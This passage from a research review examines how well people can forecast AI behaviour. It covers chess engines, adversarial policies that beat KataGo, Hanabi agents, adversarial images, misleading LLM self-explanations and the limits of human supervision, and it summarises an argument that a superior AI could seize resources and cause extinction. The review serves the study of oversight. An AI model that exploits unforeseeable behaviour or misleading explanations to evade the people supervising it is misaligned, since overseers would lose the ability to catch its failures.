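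People played much worse under that pressure. Their average loss compared with an engine's best move rose from 60 to 136 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Yet the model with the clock correctly predicted 59% of their rushed moves, compared with 55% of their unhurried ones. This may be because rushed positions have fewer sensible options, but it still shows that weaker play can be easier to predict.

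The clock had a particularly clear effect on mistakes. In positions where people were nearly out of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model with the clock as an input blundered on 11.4%, but on only 9.0% when the researchers changed that input to show plenty of time. Human observers also know that people make mistakes when they hurry, but this may be less useful for predicting a machine, which need not get worse in the same way.

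### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The closest thing to a test of whether experts can forecast a superhuman machine involves AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, to solve chess puzzles. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

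The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any verbal explanation of the ideas behind them. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before instruction | Correct after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
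| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues looked for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then chose ideas that seemed characteristic of AlphaZero's games rather than human ones. The puzzles were meant to be hard for experts, so the 25% doesn't mean grandmasters would foresee only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves in an ordinary game.

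One of them shows what the grandmasters missed. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where an enemy pawn could chase it away, and planned to retreat to the square that the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the enemy king, which makes it possible to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. An observer who looked only one step ahead would see the first move as a waste of time.

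All four players improved, but the sample is tiny. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea across 13 ideas, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Eight ideas showed gains, three no change and two losses, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each idea counts as one observation. The gain would then be less certain than reported, though chance alone would still be a fairly unlikely explanation.

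It is also unclear what the players learned. No comparison group studied other puzzles, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway.

The scoring may understate how much the grandmasters could foresee. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. They were trying to solve the puzzles, not to predict AlphaZero's move. If they had instead given probabilities for AlphaZero's move, they would have earned some credit in these cases.

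What AlphaZero learned also overlaps with human chess knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although the program had not trained on human games. The surprising moves in Schut and colleagues' puzzles often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

### Strong programs that lose

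Observers who know a program is very strong can still be wrong about whether it will win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to defeat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The opponents won by exploiting KataGo's blind spots, without playing strong Go themselves.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Its users had evidently not learned where it would make mistakes, despite watching it win for years. Predicting that KataGo would win was sensible against ordinary opponents, but not against one trained to find its mistakes.

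The weakness has been hard to fix. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses. The goal was a program that avoids mistakes people could easily correct and that an opponent trained with little computing power can't reliably beat. One defense replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, to see whether the original design had caused the weakness. All three defended programs still lost to attacks of the same general kind.

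The researchers had expected Go to be a favorable case for robustness, because Go programs are far better than people and can be made robust without becoming weaker in normal play. Given their results, it is risky to assume that a machine that is strong on average will never fail at something easy.

Neither study asked observers to forecast the games or tested human champions in a similar way, and people have exploitable habits too. But KataGo reportedly made mistakes that people could easily correct. This suggests that at least some of its failures were unlike those of a strong human player, and that observers would not have foreseen them by imagining how a person would play.

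### Beyond the board

Evidence from outside games is thin, even in 2025 and 2026. Hassabis compares move 37 to AlphaEvolve's discovery of a new way to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve is a DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. In another of his examples, at Imperial College London, a DeepMind AI system for scientific research proposed the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing and testing. Scientists who already held that hypothesis, however, might well have foreseen the system's answer.

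Neither example includes forecasts that observers made in advance. Both are also successes chosen by the head of the company that built the systems, so they can't show how often capable AI surprises experts.

The argument about stronger agents has nevertheless strongly influenced predictions about future AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose to a generally superior AI just as they lose to Stockfish at chess. They write that nobody could say exactly how people would lose, but that the AI would want the resources people need, and humanity would go extinct.

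Whether people can anticipate a better agent depends on more than its ability. People know the goal of the chess program Stockfish, and the rules limit what it can do. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine all of a chess program's strategies but can be sure it won't reach out and upset the board. A more general agent would have more options, and its goal might be unclear.

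*Vingean uncertainty* answers that observers can sometimes predict a lot without knowing the final goal. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, an AI might seek resources because they are useful for many different goals. How far this supports the book's forecast depends on how many realistic AI goals would lead to taking resources at people's expense, and games can't settle that question.

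## When is a machine easier to anticipate than a person?

Most people can predict an elevator better than they can predict a colleague. A machine is probably easier to anticipate than a person when it follows few rules, observers can see everything those rules depend on, the situation is familiar, and observers have had many chances to watch the machine. The evidence for this is patchy, because only two of the studies below had people judge both humans and machines doing the same task, and one of those collected ratings instead of predictions.

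### Scripted agents in a grid world

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses a game on a ten-by-ten grid with walls and colored blocks, in which an agent has six possible actions. Agents followed ten scripts, such as walking back and forth between two walls or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people then acted out their own interpretations of the same scripts without seeing the code.

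In one study, 25 people forecast the human players' actions. In a separate study with the same procedure, people forecast the scripted agents' actions. Observers first watched three runs by a player or agent, then watched 20 steps of a new run by the same one and forecast the next five actions.

The researchers mainly wanted to test ROTE, a forecasting program, so their statistical tests compare people's forecasts with ROTE's rather than comparing people's two sets of forecasts. ROTE uses a language model to write short programs that could explain what an agent has done so far, then runs the most likely ones to forecast what comes next. The table shows how often ROTE and an ordinary language model were right when forecasting about ten steps ahead.

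| Forecaster | Scripted agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, asked directly | 34% | 17% |
| Random guess among six actions | 17% | 17% |

The scripted agents were much easier than the human players for both forecasters to predict. In the reported results, ROTE forecast human players about as well as people did, and there was no significant difference between ROTE and people on the scripted agents. People therefore probably found the scripted agents easier too, which would be a negative predictability gap. This is only an inference, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that ROTE and people forecast equally well. ROTE also had less information, since it received only the current run.

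Even if the gap is real, randomness may not fully explain it. Two people told to patrol a grid may understand the instruction differently, and anyone can press the wrong key. The players were also imitating scripts, so they behaved more regularly than people pursuing their own goals. The scripts were far simpler than most of the machines discussed so far.

People were better than ROTE at predicting human players who had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE did better on some repetitive movements, such as walking in an L shape. Observers may be better at recognizing what a person wants than at tracking a routine with no obvious purpose.

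### Partners in a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five stacks in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. A player has to work out why a partner gave a hint, so a partner whose reasons are hard to infer is a serious problem.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games of Hanabi with each of two AI partners, SmartBot and Other-Play, without being told which was which. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game through reinforcement learning, using a method designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

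The teams scored about equally well with SmartBot and Other-Play, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. At the end of the experiment, they said they understood it better, trusted it more and found it more reliable. Three players scored 24 in a game with Other-Play. All three still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although their three-game totals with it were 20 to 35 points lower than with Other-Play.

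Perceived predictability therefore didn't simply follow the score. But the study measured it only by asking whether a partner was reliable, and players could have taken "reliable" to mean that it played well. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that players found the learned partner unpredictable, but nobody asked them to forecast its moves. Reliability ratings after each game also didn't differ significantly between the two partners, and a difference appeared only when players compared them directly at the end.

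*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 241 people, confirmed that a team's score is only a weak guide to how much people like an AI partner. It also contains a clue about why Other-Play is hard to read. In games between AI agents, the study measured the entropy of each agent's moves, which is higher when an agent spreads its moves more evenly over the available types. The entropy was 2.73 for SmartBot, 2.74 for Other-Play and 2.91 for a bot that moved at random, so SmartBot's mix of moves was about as varied as Other-Play's.

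A better explanation is that SmartBot's rules include conventions that human players commonly use. Other-Play can develop its own conventions during training, and some versions use a hint about color to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. A person would need to watch many games to discover this convention. Experienced players rated Other-Play worse than novices did, perhaps because they had firmer expectations about what a hint should mean.

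Neither experiment included a human partner, but *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) did. In that study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The students found out whether each partner was human only after playing with it, then rated statements about it from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

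| Partner | "It was predictable how [the partner] would react" | Average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Learned agent | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The rule-based agent matched the human partner on predictability, though it did slightly worse overall. Its programmers had based its rules on how people play. The learned agent had trained only with that rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner often make more mistakes with other partners. The learned agent's low rating for predictability may partly reflect bad play, since it got low ratings for nearly everything.

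These direct comparisons rely on ratings of how predictable machines and people seem. Schuff and colleagues found that such ratings can be almost unrelated to how well people predict a machine. At most, the Hanabi results suggest that a machine with familiar rules can seem as predictable as a person.

### Images made to fool a classifier

Image classifiers can confidently give absurd labels to patterns that look meaningless to people, but Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess those labels. They told online participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to choose the answer it had given. In one test, people saw a round golden blob and had to decide whether the machine had called it a bagel or a pretzel.

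The paper's headline figures count how many people did better than chance, which 88% did when choosing among 48 labels. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that participants counted as agreeing with the classifier if they matched it on just 2 of 48 images. About 45% of blindfolded participants would have met that standard too.

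Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which people matched the classifier. The last column below, calculated from their figures, runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect forecasts).

| What people chose between | Agreement | Chance | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's label and a random one | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
| The classifier's first and second choices | 62% | 50% | 0.23 |
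| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 0.08 |
| Eight images resembling television static | 29% | 12.5% | 0.19 |
| Nine digits, for an altered handwritten digit | 16% | 11% | 0.06 |
| Two labels, for a photograph with a small altered patch | 73% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Two labels, for a 3D object with an altered surface | 60% | 50% | 0.19 |

People clearly knew something about how the classifiers would respond, but much of their success depended on having an implausible alternative to reject. With 48 labels to choose from, nobody matched the classifier on half the images.

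Dujmović and colleagues tested this by choosing the alternative labels themselves. The classifier had labeled an image containing a glowing orange curve "volcano". The other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could plausibly contain a similar shape. Across ten images with four options each, people agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time with these alternatives and 49.8% of the time with random ones. Guessing would give 25%. The classifier had a thousand labels to choose from and was more than 99% confident in the ones it gave.

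The lower figure isn't neutral either, because the researchers picked the alternatives by eye for how tempting they looked, and tempting enough alternatives can make almost any forecaster look bad. How well people can anticipate a classifier depends on which mistakes a supervisor needs to tell apart. Someone checking whether a car will misread a speed limit sign has only a few numbers to consider, while someone checking a general photo search may have thousands of labels.

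The choice of images also matters. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images by a standard method, and people did no better than chance on them. Zhou and Firestone had avoided images with changes too small to see, which they doubted people could decipher.

People did about equally well whether they tried to think like the machine or said what the picture looked like. Agreement among 48 labels was 10% in both cases. So projecting their own perception onto the classifier seems to have helped them anticipate it, because it was responding to some of the same colors and shapes that they noticed.

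This does not make the classifiers easier to anticipate than people. Dujmović and colleagues found that, when the other answer options were plausible, people agreed with one another more than with the classifiers. An observer who assumed that others would answer as they did would therefore have predicted another person better than a classifier. On ordinary photographs, where classifiers can be about as accurate as adults, the same method should work well for both.

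### Consistency is not enough

A fixed algorithm gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, but people often don't. Experts can disagree with their own earlier judgments when they see a case again. In the forecasting tournaments that Satopää and colleagues analyzed, training improved people's forecasts mostly by reducing this kind of noise.

Consistency raises the maximum accuracy an observer can reach when predicting choices. That maximum is about 85% for people who change their choice on a quarter of repeated bets, and 100% for a fixed betting algorithm. In this example, consistency alone can therefore improve accuracy by at most about 15 percentage points, and an observer who misunderstands the algorithm can easily lose more than that. The AI in Anderson and colleagues' tank game had no randomness, yet most observers misjudged several of its choices.

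The image experiments show the same thing with many machines. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images to which ten different neural networks tended to give the same label. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were tempting. A person could therefore have forecast a network's labels very well after seeing another network's answers, but not from the images alone.

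A bank could make its lending decisions more consistent by replacing its loan officers with a formula. Applicants would find the decisions easier to predict if the formula were short and they knew it, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. A secret formula with hundreds of variables would be just as consistent, but applicants might find its decisions harder to predict than the loan officers' decisions.

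### Surprises in the cockpit

Even fixed rules written by engineers can surprise trained users. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that deterministic cockpit automation sometimes surprised airline pilots. The systems had many modes, and the same input could have different effects depending on the mode. Some systems could also change mode without a new command from the pilot, such as when the plane reached a chosen altitude.

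Suppose a pilot sets an autopilot dial to 33. In one mode, the plane descends at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a ground speed of 140 knots is about 820 feet per minute. In another, it descends at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. A pilot who knows the mode can forecast the descent almost exactly, but one who sees only the dial and thinks the two modes equally likely has only an even chance of guessing which descent will follow.

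A busy pilot may not notice which mode is active, even when it is displayed. Prediction depends on whether the observer has taken in the relevant information, and more modes mean more to keep track of. A pilot can learn from the manual what each mode does, but not which one is active at a given moment.

A system may also respond to something the crew cannot easily check. Huang et al. (2023) cite news reports about the two Boeing 737 Max 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. In both, an automatic system called MCAS wrongly detected a stall and pushed the aircraft's nose down. A rule such as "lower the nose if a stall is near" is easy to state, but a pilot who can see that no stall is near would not expect the system to apply it unless they knew what it had detected.

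These cases involve only machines. A human copilot can also act on a false belief, but usually mentions it, and the captain can ask about it.

### What makes a fixed rule easy to learn

A short calculation shows why the number of rules, the visibility of the machine's state, the familiarity of its inputs and the observer's experience all matter. Suppose a machine always does the same thing in the same situation, and an observer can distinguish k situations. The observer predicts that the machine will do whatever it did the last time it was in that situation. This prediction can fail only when a situation is new, so the observer will make at most k mistakes, however long the machine runs.

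A person who varies will keep causing mistakes. If the person does the usual thing with probability p, an observer who knows the person's habits perfectly will still make (1 − p)n mistakes on average over n forecasts. The machine is sure to cause fewer once

n > k / (1 − p)

The table uses rock, paper, scissors as an example. It compares algorithms that follow a fixed pattern with a human opponent whose moves an observer can predict at most half the time.

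| What the algorithm's next move depends on | Situations to learn | Rounds after which it must be easier |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last move | 3 | 6 |
| Both players' last moves | 9 | 18 |
| Both players' last two moves | 81 | 162 |

Real observers don't remember every situation perfectly, so they will need longer than this. They may also never realize which features of the situation matter. According to *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, people who play repeatedly against algorithms readily exploit simple patterns, such as an opponent that always plays rock after paper, but struggle to detect more complex ones. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments with Marvin, people likewise learned simple error boundaries more easily.

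The limit of k mistakes no longer holds if the machine's action depends on something the observer can't see, because the same visible situation can keep leading to different actions. Sometimes the observer can recover the missing information from what the machine did earlier. One of the scripts in the grid world sweeps back and forth, first down the grid and then up again. Its position alone doesn't reveal which way it will turn, but its last few moves usually do. A pilot who has just taken over an aircraft can't use this method, because they haven't seen what the aircraft did earlier.

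Unfamiliar inputs increase k, because an observer can be wrong about each new kind of situation. Another grid-world agent appears to patrol the outer wall, but its script also makes it avoid colored blocks. An observer who has only seen it on a clear path will predict its moves perfectly until it meets a block. A software update can change how a machine behaves in any situation, including those the observer has already seen.

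Practice may help people anticipate even very strange machines. In the preprint of their study, Zhou and Firestone (2018) report that people got better at matching labels to the static-like images as the test went on, with a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and position in the sequence. But the same eight images stayed on the screen while the labels changed, so people may simply have ruled out images they had already used.

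People can meet these conditions too. Pedestrians waiting for a green light are easy to predict because they follow a familiar rule and everyone can see the light. But a machine can follow such a rule without breaking it out of boredom or hurry. However, the machines that meet all four conditions tend to be simple ones, like elevators. A learned system that handles many kinds of input will usually fail at least one.

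## Can explanations or experience make machines easier to anticipate?

Explanations sometimes help people predict what a machine will do, but the gains are mostly small, and people's confidence can rise far more than their accuracy. Experience helps if the machine's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The experiments below only involve predicting machines, so they can show that a machine became easier to anticipate, but not that it became as easy to anticipate as a person.

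### Testing an explanation by forecasting

A system is simulatable if people can forecast its behavior on new inputs. The obvious way to test an explanation is to compare how accurately people forecast the system's behavior with and without the explanation.

The design of the test matters, though. Suppose a spam filter displays the message "blocked because of the word *prize*". If people then have to predict what the filter did with that email, they can read the answer off the message, so the test has to use other emails. Some explanations also reveal the answer people are supposed to predict. LIME, a common method that estimates how much each word pushed a decision one way or the other, normally displays the system's answer as well. And if the system is usually right, people can score well by answering the question themselves, so a fair test needs as many of the system's mistakes as its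 correct answers.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests to meet all these conditions. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict the answers of two programs, one that labels film reviews positive or negative and one that uses census records to classify people as earning over $50,000 or not. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a program's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the program's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

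The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when students saw explanations. It groups the same forecasts in two ways, by program and by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| A rule that nearly guarantees the answer | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| A similar known case (a prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
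| Small edits that would flip the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these gains are statistically significant, LIME's on income records (p = 0.014) and the prototypes' in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even these are modest evidence, because the table has 20 results and about one in 20 should reach significance by chance. The margins of error are wide, at 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may work too. Students also forecast the same inputs twice, and seeing them again may have improved their forecasts.

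Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether their forecasts would be right. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' forecasts.

One of the failures shows that an explanation can be accurate but useless. A program labeled a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and the rule given as an explanation was that the review contained "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and the students had to guess.

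### When language models explain themselves

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chatbot's plain-English explanations of its answers let people predict its answers to related questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

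On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, people using the explanations correctly predicted about 77% of GPT-3.5's answers and 81% to 84% of GPT-4's. These figures include only questions that the explanation seemed to settle, about 59% of the related questions generated for the test. No group made predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's other answers. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict its answers.

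Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people forecast GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct forecasts in 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 6 points on questions with added background facts to a loss of 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5, although Hong and Roth call the improvement consistent in their abstract.

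The participants' notes suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. They seem to have done badly when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned, or when a persuasive detail in the explanation was irrelevant to the new answer.

### Do newer models explain themselves better?

The main test of newer models is more encouraging, but its forecasters were AI models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then forecast its answer about a patient who differed in only one or two details.

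Explanations improved the forecasts for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This removed 11% to 37% of the errors forecasters made without explanations.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five forecasters got the answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

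These gains may not carry over to people. In the study with 28 participants, an AI judge made the same yes-or-no forecast as the human forecaster only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

The kind of explanation also matters. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small open models questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then forecast each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

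| What GPT-5-mini saw | Gain in exactly correct forecasts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The word that most influenced the original answer | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The sentence that most influenced it | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A reason the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning the model wrote before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning appears to help forecasts most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that produced it. Llama 3's reasoning improved forecasts of its own answers by 24.0 points and forecasts of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentioned the subject of the new question, which made it almost obvious that the model would decline to answer.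 A person who had read the passage carefully might gain much less from the reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

If models' own explanations are unreliable, researchers could try to explain behavior from a model's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that turn this activity into words. The researchers first collected cases in which editing a prompt greatly changed a model's behavior. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30.

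Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then saw a conversation and a proposed edit and forecast whether the edit would change the behavior. None of the tools improved its forecasts. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. One tool's output stated the cause explicitly in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

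The researchers also trained models to explain their own behavior. The explanations helped weak AI forecasters but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong forecaster already does fairly well from the conversation alone, so a bad explanation can reduce its accuracy more. The same may be true of an experienced human supervisor, though the researchers didn't test this.

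### Causal graphs for a strategy game

People watching a game agent may care more about where its strategy is heading than about why it made one move. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes software that graphs how the numbers of different units affect one another in MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. In one position, the graph shows that a blue barracks leads to more blue ranged units, which lead to fewer red heavy units. An observer could infer that the blue agent is about to build ranged units.

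Eight people with over seven years' experience of strategy games looked at a game position and chose from several options what would happen a few steps later. All eight forecasts made with a graph were right. Four of eight were right in the comparison condition, where the experts had no graph but could look back at earlier positions and see numerical scores for how much each feature had influenced the agent.

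This result is promising, but the sample is tiny. Each expert worked under both conditions, on different questions. If each made one forecast per condition, as seems likely from the totals, four experts did better with the graph and none did worse. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and not designed for statistical comparisons.

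The graph also described the position the experts were forecasting from and helped them as they made their forecasts, so the result doesn't show that they had learned anything they could use on a new position without the graph. Reading the graph also took some skill. One expert initially mistook a trade-off between two kinds of unit for a contradiction.

### Telling people where a machine fails

A supervisor who only needs to foresee errors might do better with a list of the machine's known weaknesses than with an explanation of each decision. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions of weaknesses with 225 people, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite photographs or identified birds. Some worked alone, some with an AI, and some with an AI plus warnings about its performance on particular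 kinds of item, such as very short reviews.

The AI was really a set of prepared answers. Everyone who used it was told it was 90% accurate. It was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but its weak spots were covered by two groups of five items, and it was right on only 40% of one group and 20% of the other. People who saw warnings did better than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds, but they did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without warnings.

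The warnings didn't help on satellite photographs, where people were already about 90% accurate alone and could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. The warnings also didn't make people more accurate on the reviews they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Yet there were only two possible answers, so reversing the AI's answer would have been right 60% of the time in one group of reviews and 80% in the other.

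People could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart unaided, but when they had the AI without warnings, they tended to accept its mistakes. Warnings brought their accuracy back up, as intended. In all three tasks, people who saw warnings also seemed to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right.

This experiment measured the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, not how well the person could predict the AI's behavior. Someone may predict that the AI will confuse two wren species without being able to tell which species the bird is.

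### Watching a machine learn

Experience could also help, especially if people watch a machine from the start of its training. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One was learning to clean a room without breaking the vases, and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. People's estimates of how much each robot had learned followed its real progress, including which robot was ahead at each stage.

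They explained how the robots learned in much more human terms, describing robots that remembered, planned and reasoned about the room. In an earlier set of nine interviews, one goal people inferred was to reach the exit as safely as possible, though the agent's rewards did not include safety. Someone who believed this might wrongly expect the agent to be cautious in a new room. But Hilpert and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts, so it isn't clear how often such beliefs would lead to wrong predictions.

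Evidence is mixed on whether feedback after each forecast improves people's forecasts. It did not in the tank game, but players of the assembly-line game learned simple patterns in Marvin's errors. Practice at the task itself seems to help little, since better players in the spacecraft experiment were no better at forecasting.

### Which problems can these remedies solve?

Explanations and feedback help most when people have a wrong idea of how the agent works. Even changing how the agent is presented can help. For example, people were better at dividing work with an AI described as a "black box" than with one that had a human name.

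Explanations cannot remove the randomness in a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated how many forecasting errors this randomness causes by having two models answer the same questions repeatedly. A forecaster who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would avoid 78% of the errors that the AI forecasters made without explanations for Qwen3-32B, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual explanations removed about 35% of those errors for both models. Randomness therefore caused only a minority of the remaining errors, and better explanations could in principle remove many of the others.

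Machine behavior is harder to anticipate in new situations, because an explanation of one decision may not apply to the next. A list of weaknesses can include only those already found, and a software update can make the list wrong. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new warnings with each update, which would at least let users know that their old habits may no longer work.

Fine-grained actions are also still hard to predict. People can use a graph of unit numbers to guess which army will grow, but not where a particular soldier will step. In the tank game, explanations improved people's descriptions of the AI but not their forecasts overall. The tests above required only a single answer or a forecast a few steps ahead, so they provide little evidence about long tasks. The four grandmasters' improvement on AlphaZero's puzzles is still the best evidence that study helps with superhuman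 strategies, but it is weak.

None of these experiments measured the predictability gap, because their observers never forecast human behavior. Explanations or experience narrow the gap only if they improve forecasts of machines more than forecasts of people, and a human pilot can also explain a plan or become more familiar over time. The gap in the spacecraft experiment was about 9 percentage points. The two significant gains in Hase and Bansal's tests were about that large, but GPT-4's explanations improved observers' forecasts by only 2 points.

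## Where does this leave human control?

Human control of a machine is credible if a supervisor can foresee or detect a failure in time to intervene, and has the power and a reason to do so. A safety driver who sees the car drifting toward the curb but cannot steer lacks the power. An office worker whose pay depends on how many chatbot answers they approve can reject a bad one but has little reason to.

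Kandul and colleagues' spacecraft experiment is the only source below that directly compares people and machines. The others are laws, policy positions and arguments, most of them about machines alone.

### When does a supervisor need foresight?

A supervisor most needs to predict what a machine will do when it acts fast or when nobody can undo the action. Suppose the safety driver in a self-driving car takes two seconds to notice a mistake and correct it. At 50 kilometers an hour the car covers about 28 meters in that time, so the driver has to see trouble coming at least that far ahead. By contrast, if a program renames a folder of files badly, somebody can restore the old names the next day.

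Supervisors may also need to anticipate slow actions if they are irreversible. If a program takes an hour to delete the only copy of a database, a supervisor who learns of it afterwards cannot restore it.

Checking results afterwards is a good substitute for predicting them only if the check covers the mistakes that matter. For example, a reviewer who reads only the documents a program kept will never find the ones it wrongly threw away.

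According to Kandul and colleagues, people want human control both to prevent mistakes and to make sure that somebody is responsible for them. If a company appoints a supervisor who has no realistic chance of foreseeing a failure, it has somebody to hold responsible but has not made mistakes less likely. The supervisor then takes the blame for accidents they could not have prevented.

### How many false alarms?

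The students' forecasts in the spacecraft experiment show how hard supervision becomes when failures are rare. The calculation below is only an illustration, because it relies on the untested assumption that the students' error rates would stay the same at a different failure rate.

Students who knew who was flying forecast failure for 54.2% of the AI's failed landings and 38.4% of its successful ones. For the human operator, the figures were 65.9% and 30.2%. If f is the failure rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

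share of alarms that are right = fH / [fH + (1 − f)F]

At the experiment's failure rate of 40%, this gives 48% for the AI and 59% for the human. The next table uses a landing failure rate of only 1%.

| Per 1,000 landings, of which 10 fail | AI | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the supervisor catches | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| False alarms | 380 | 299 |
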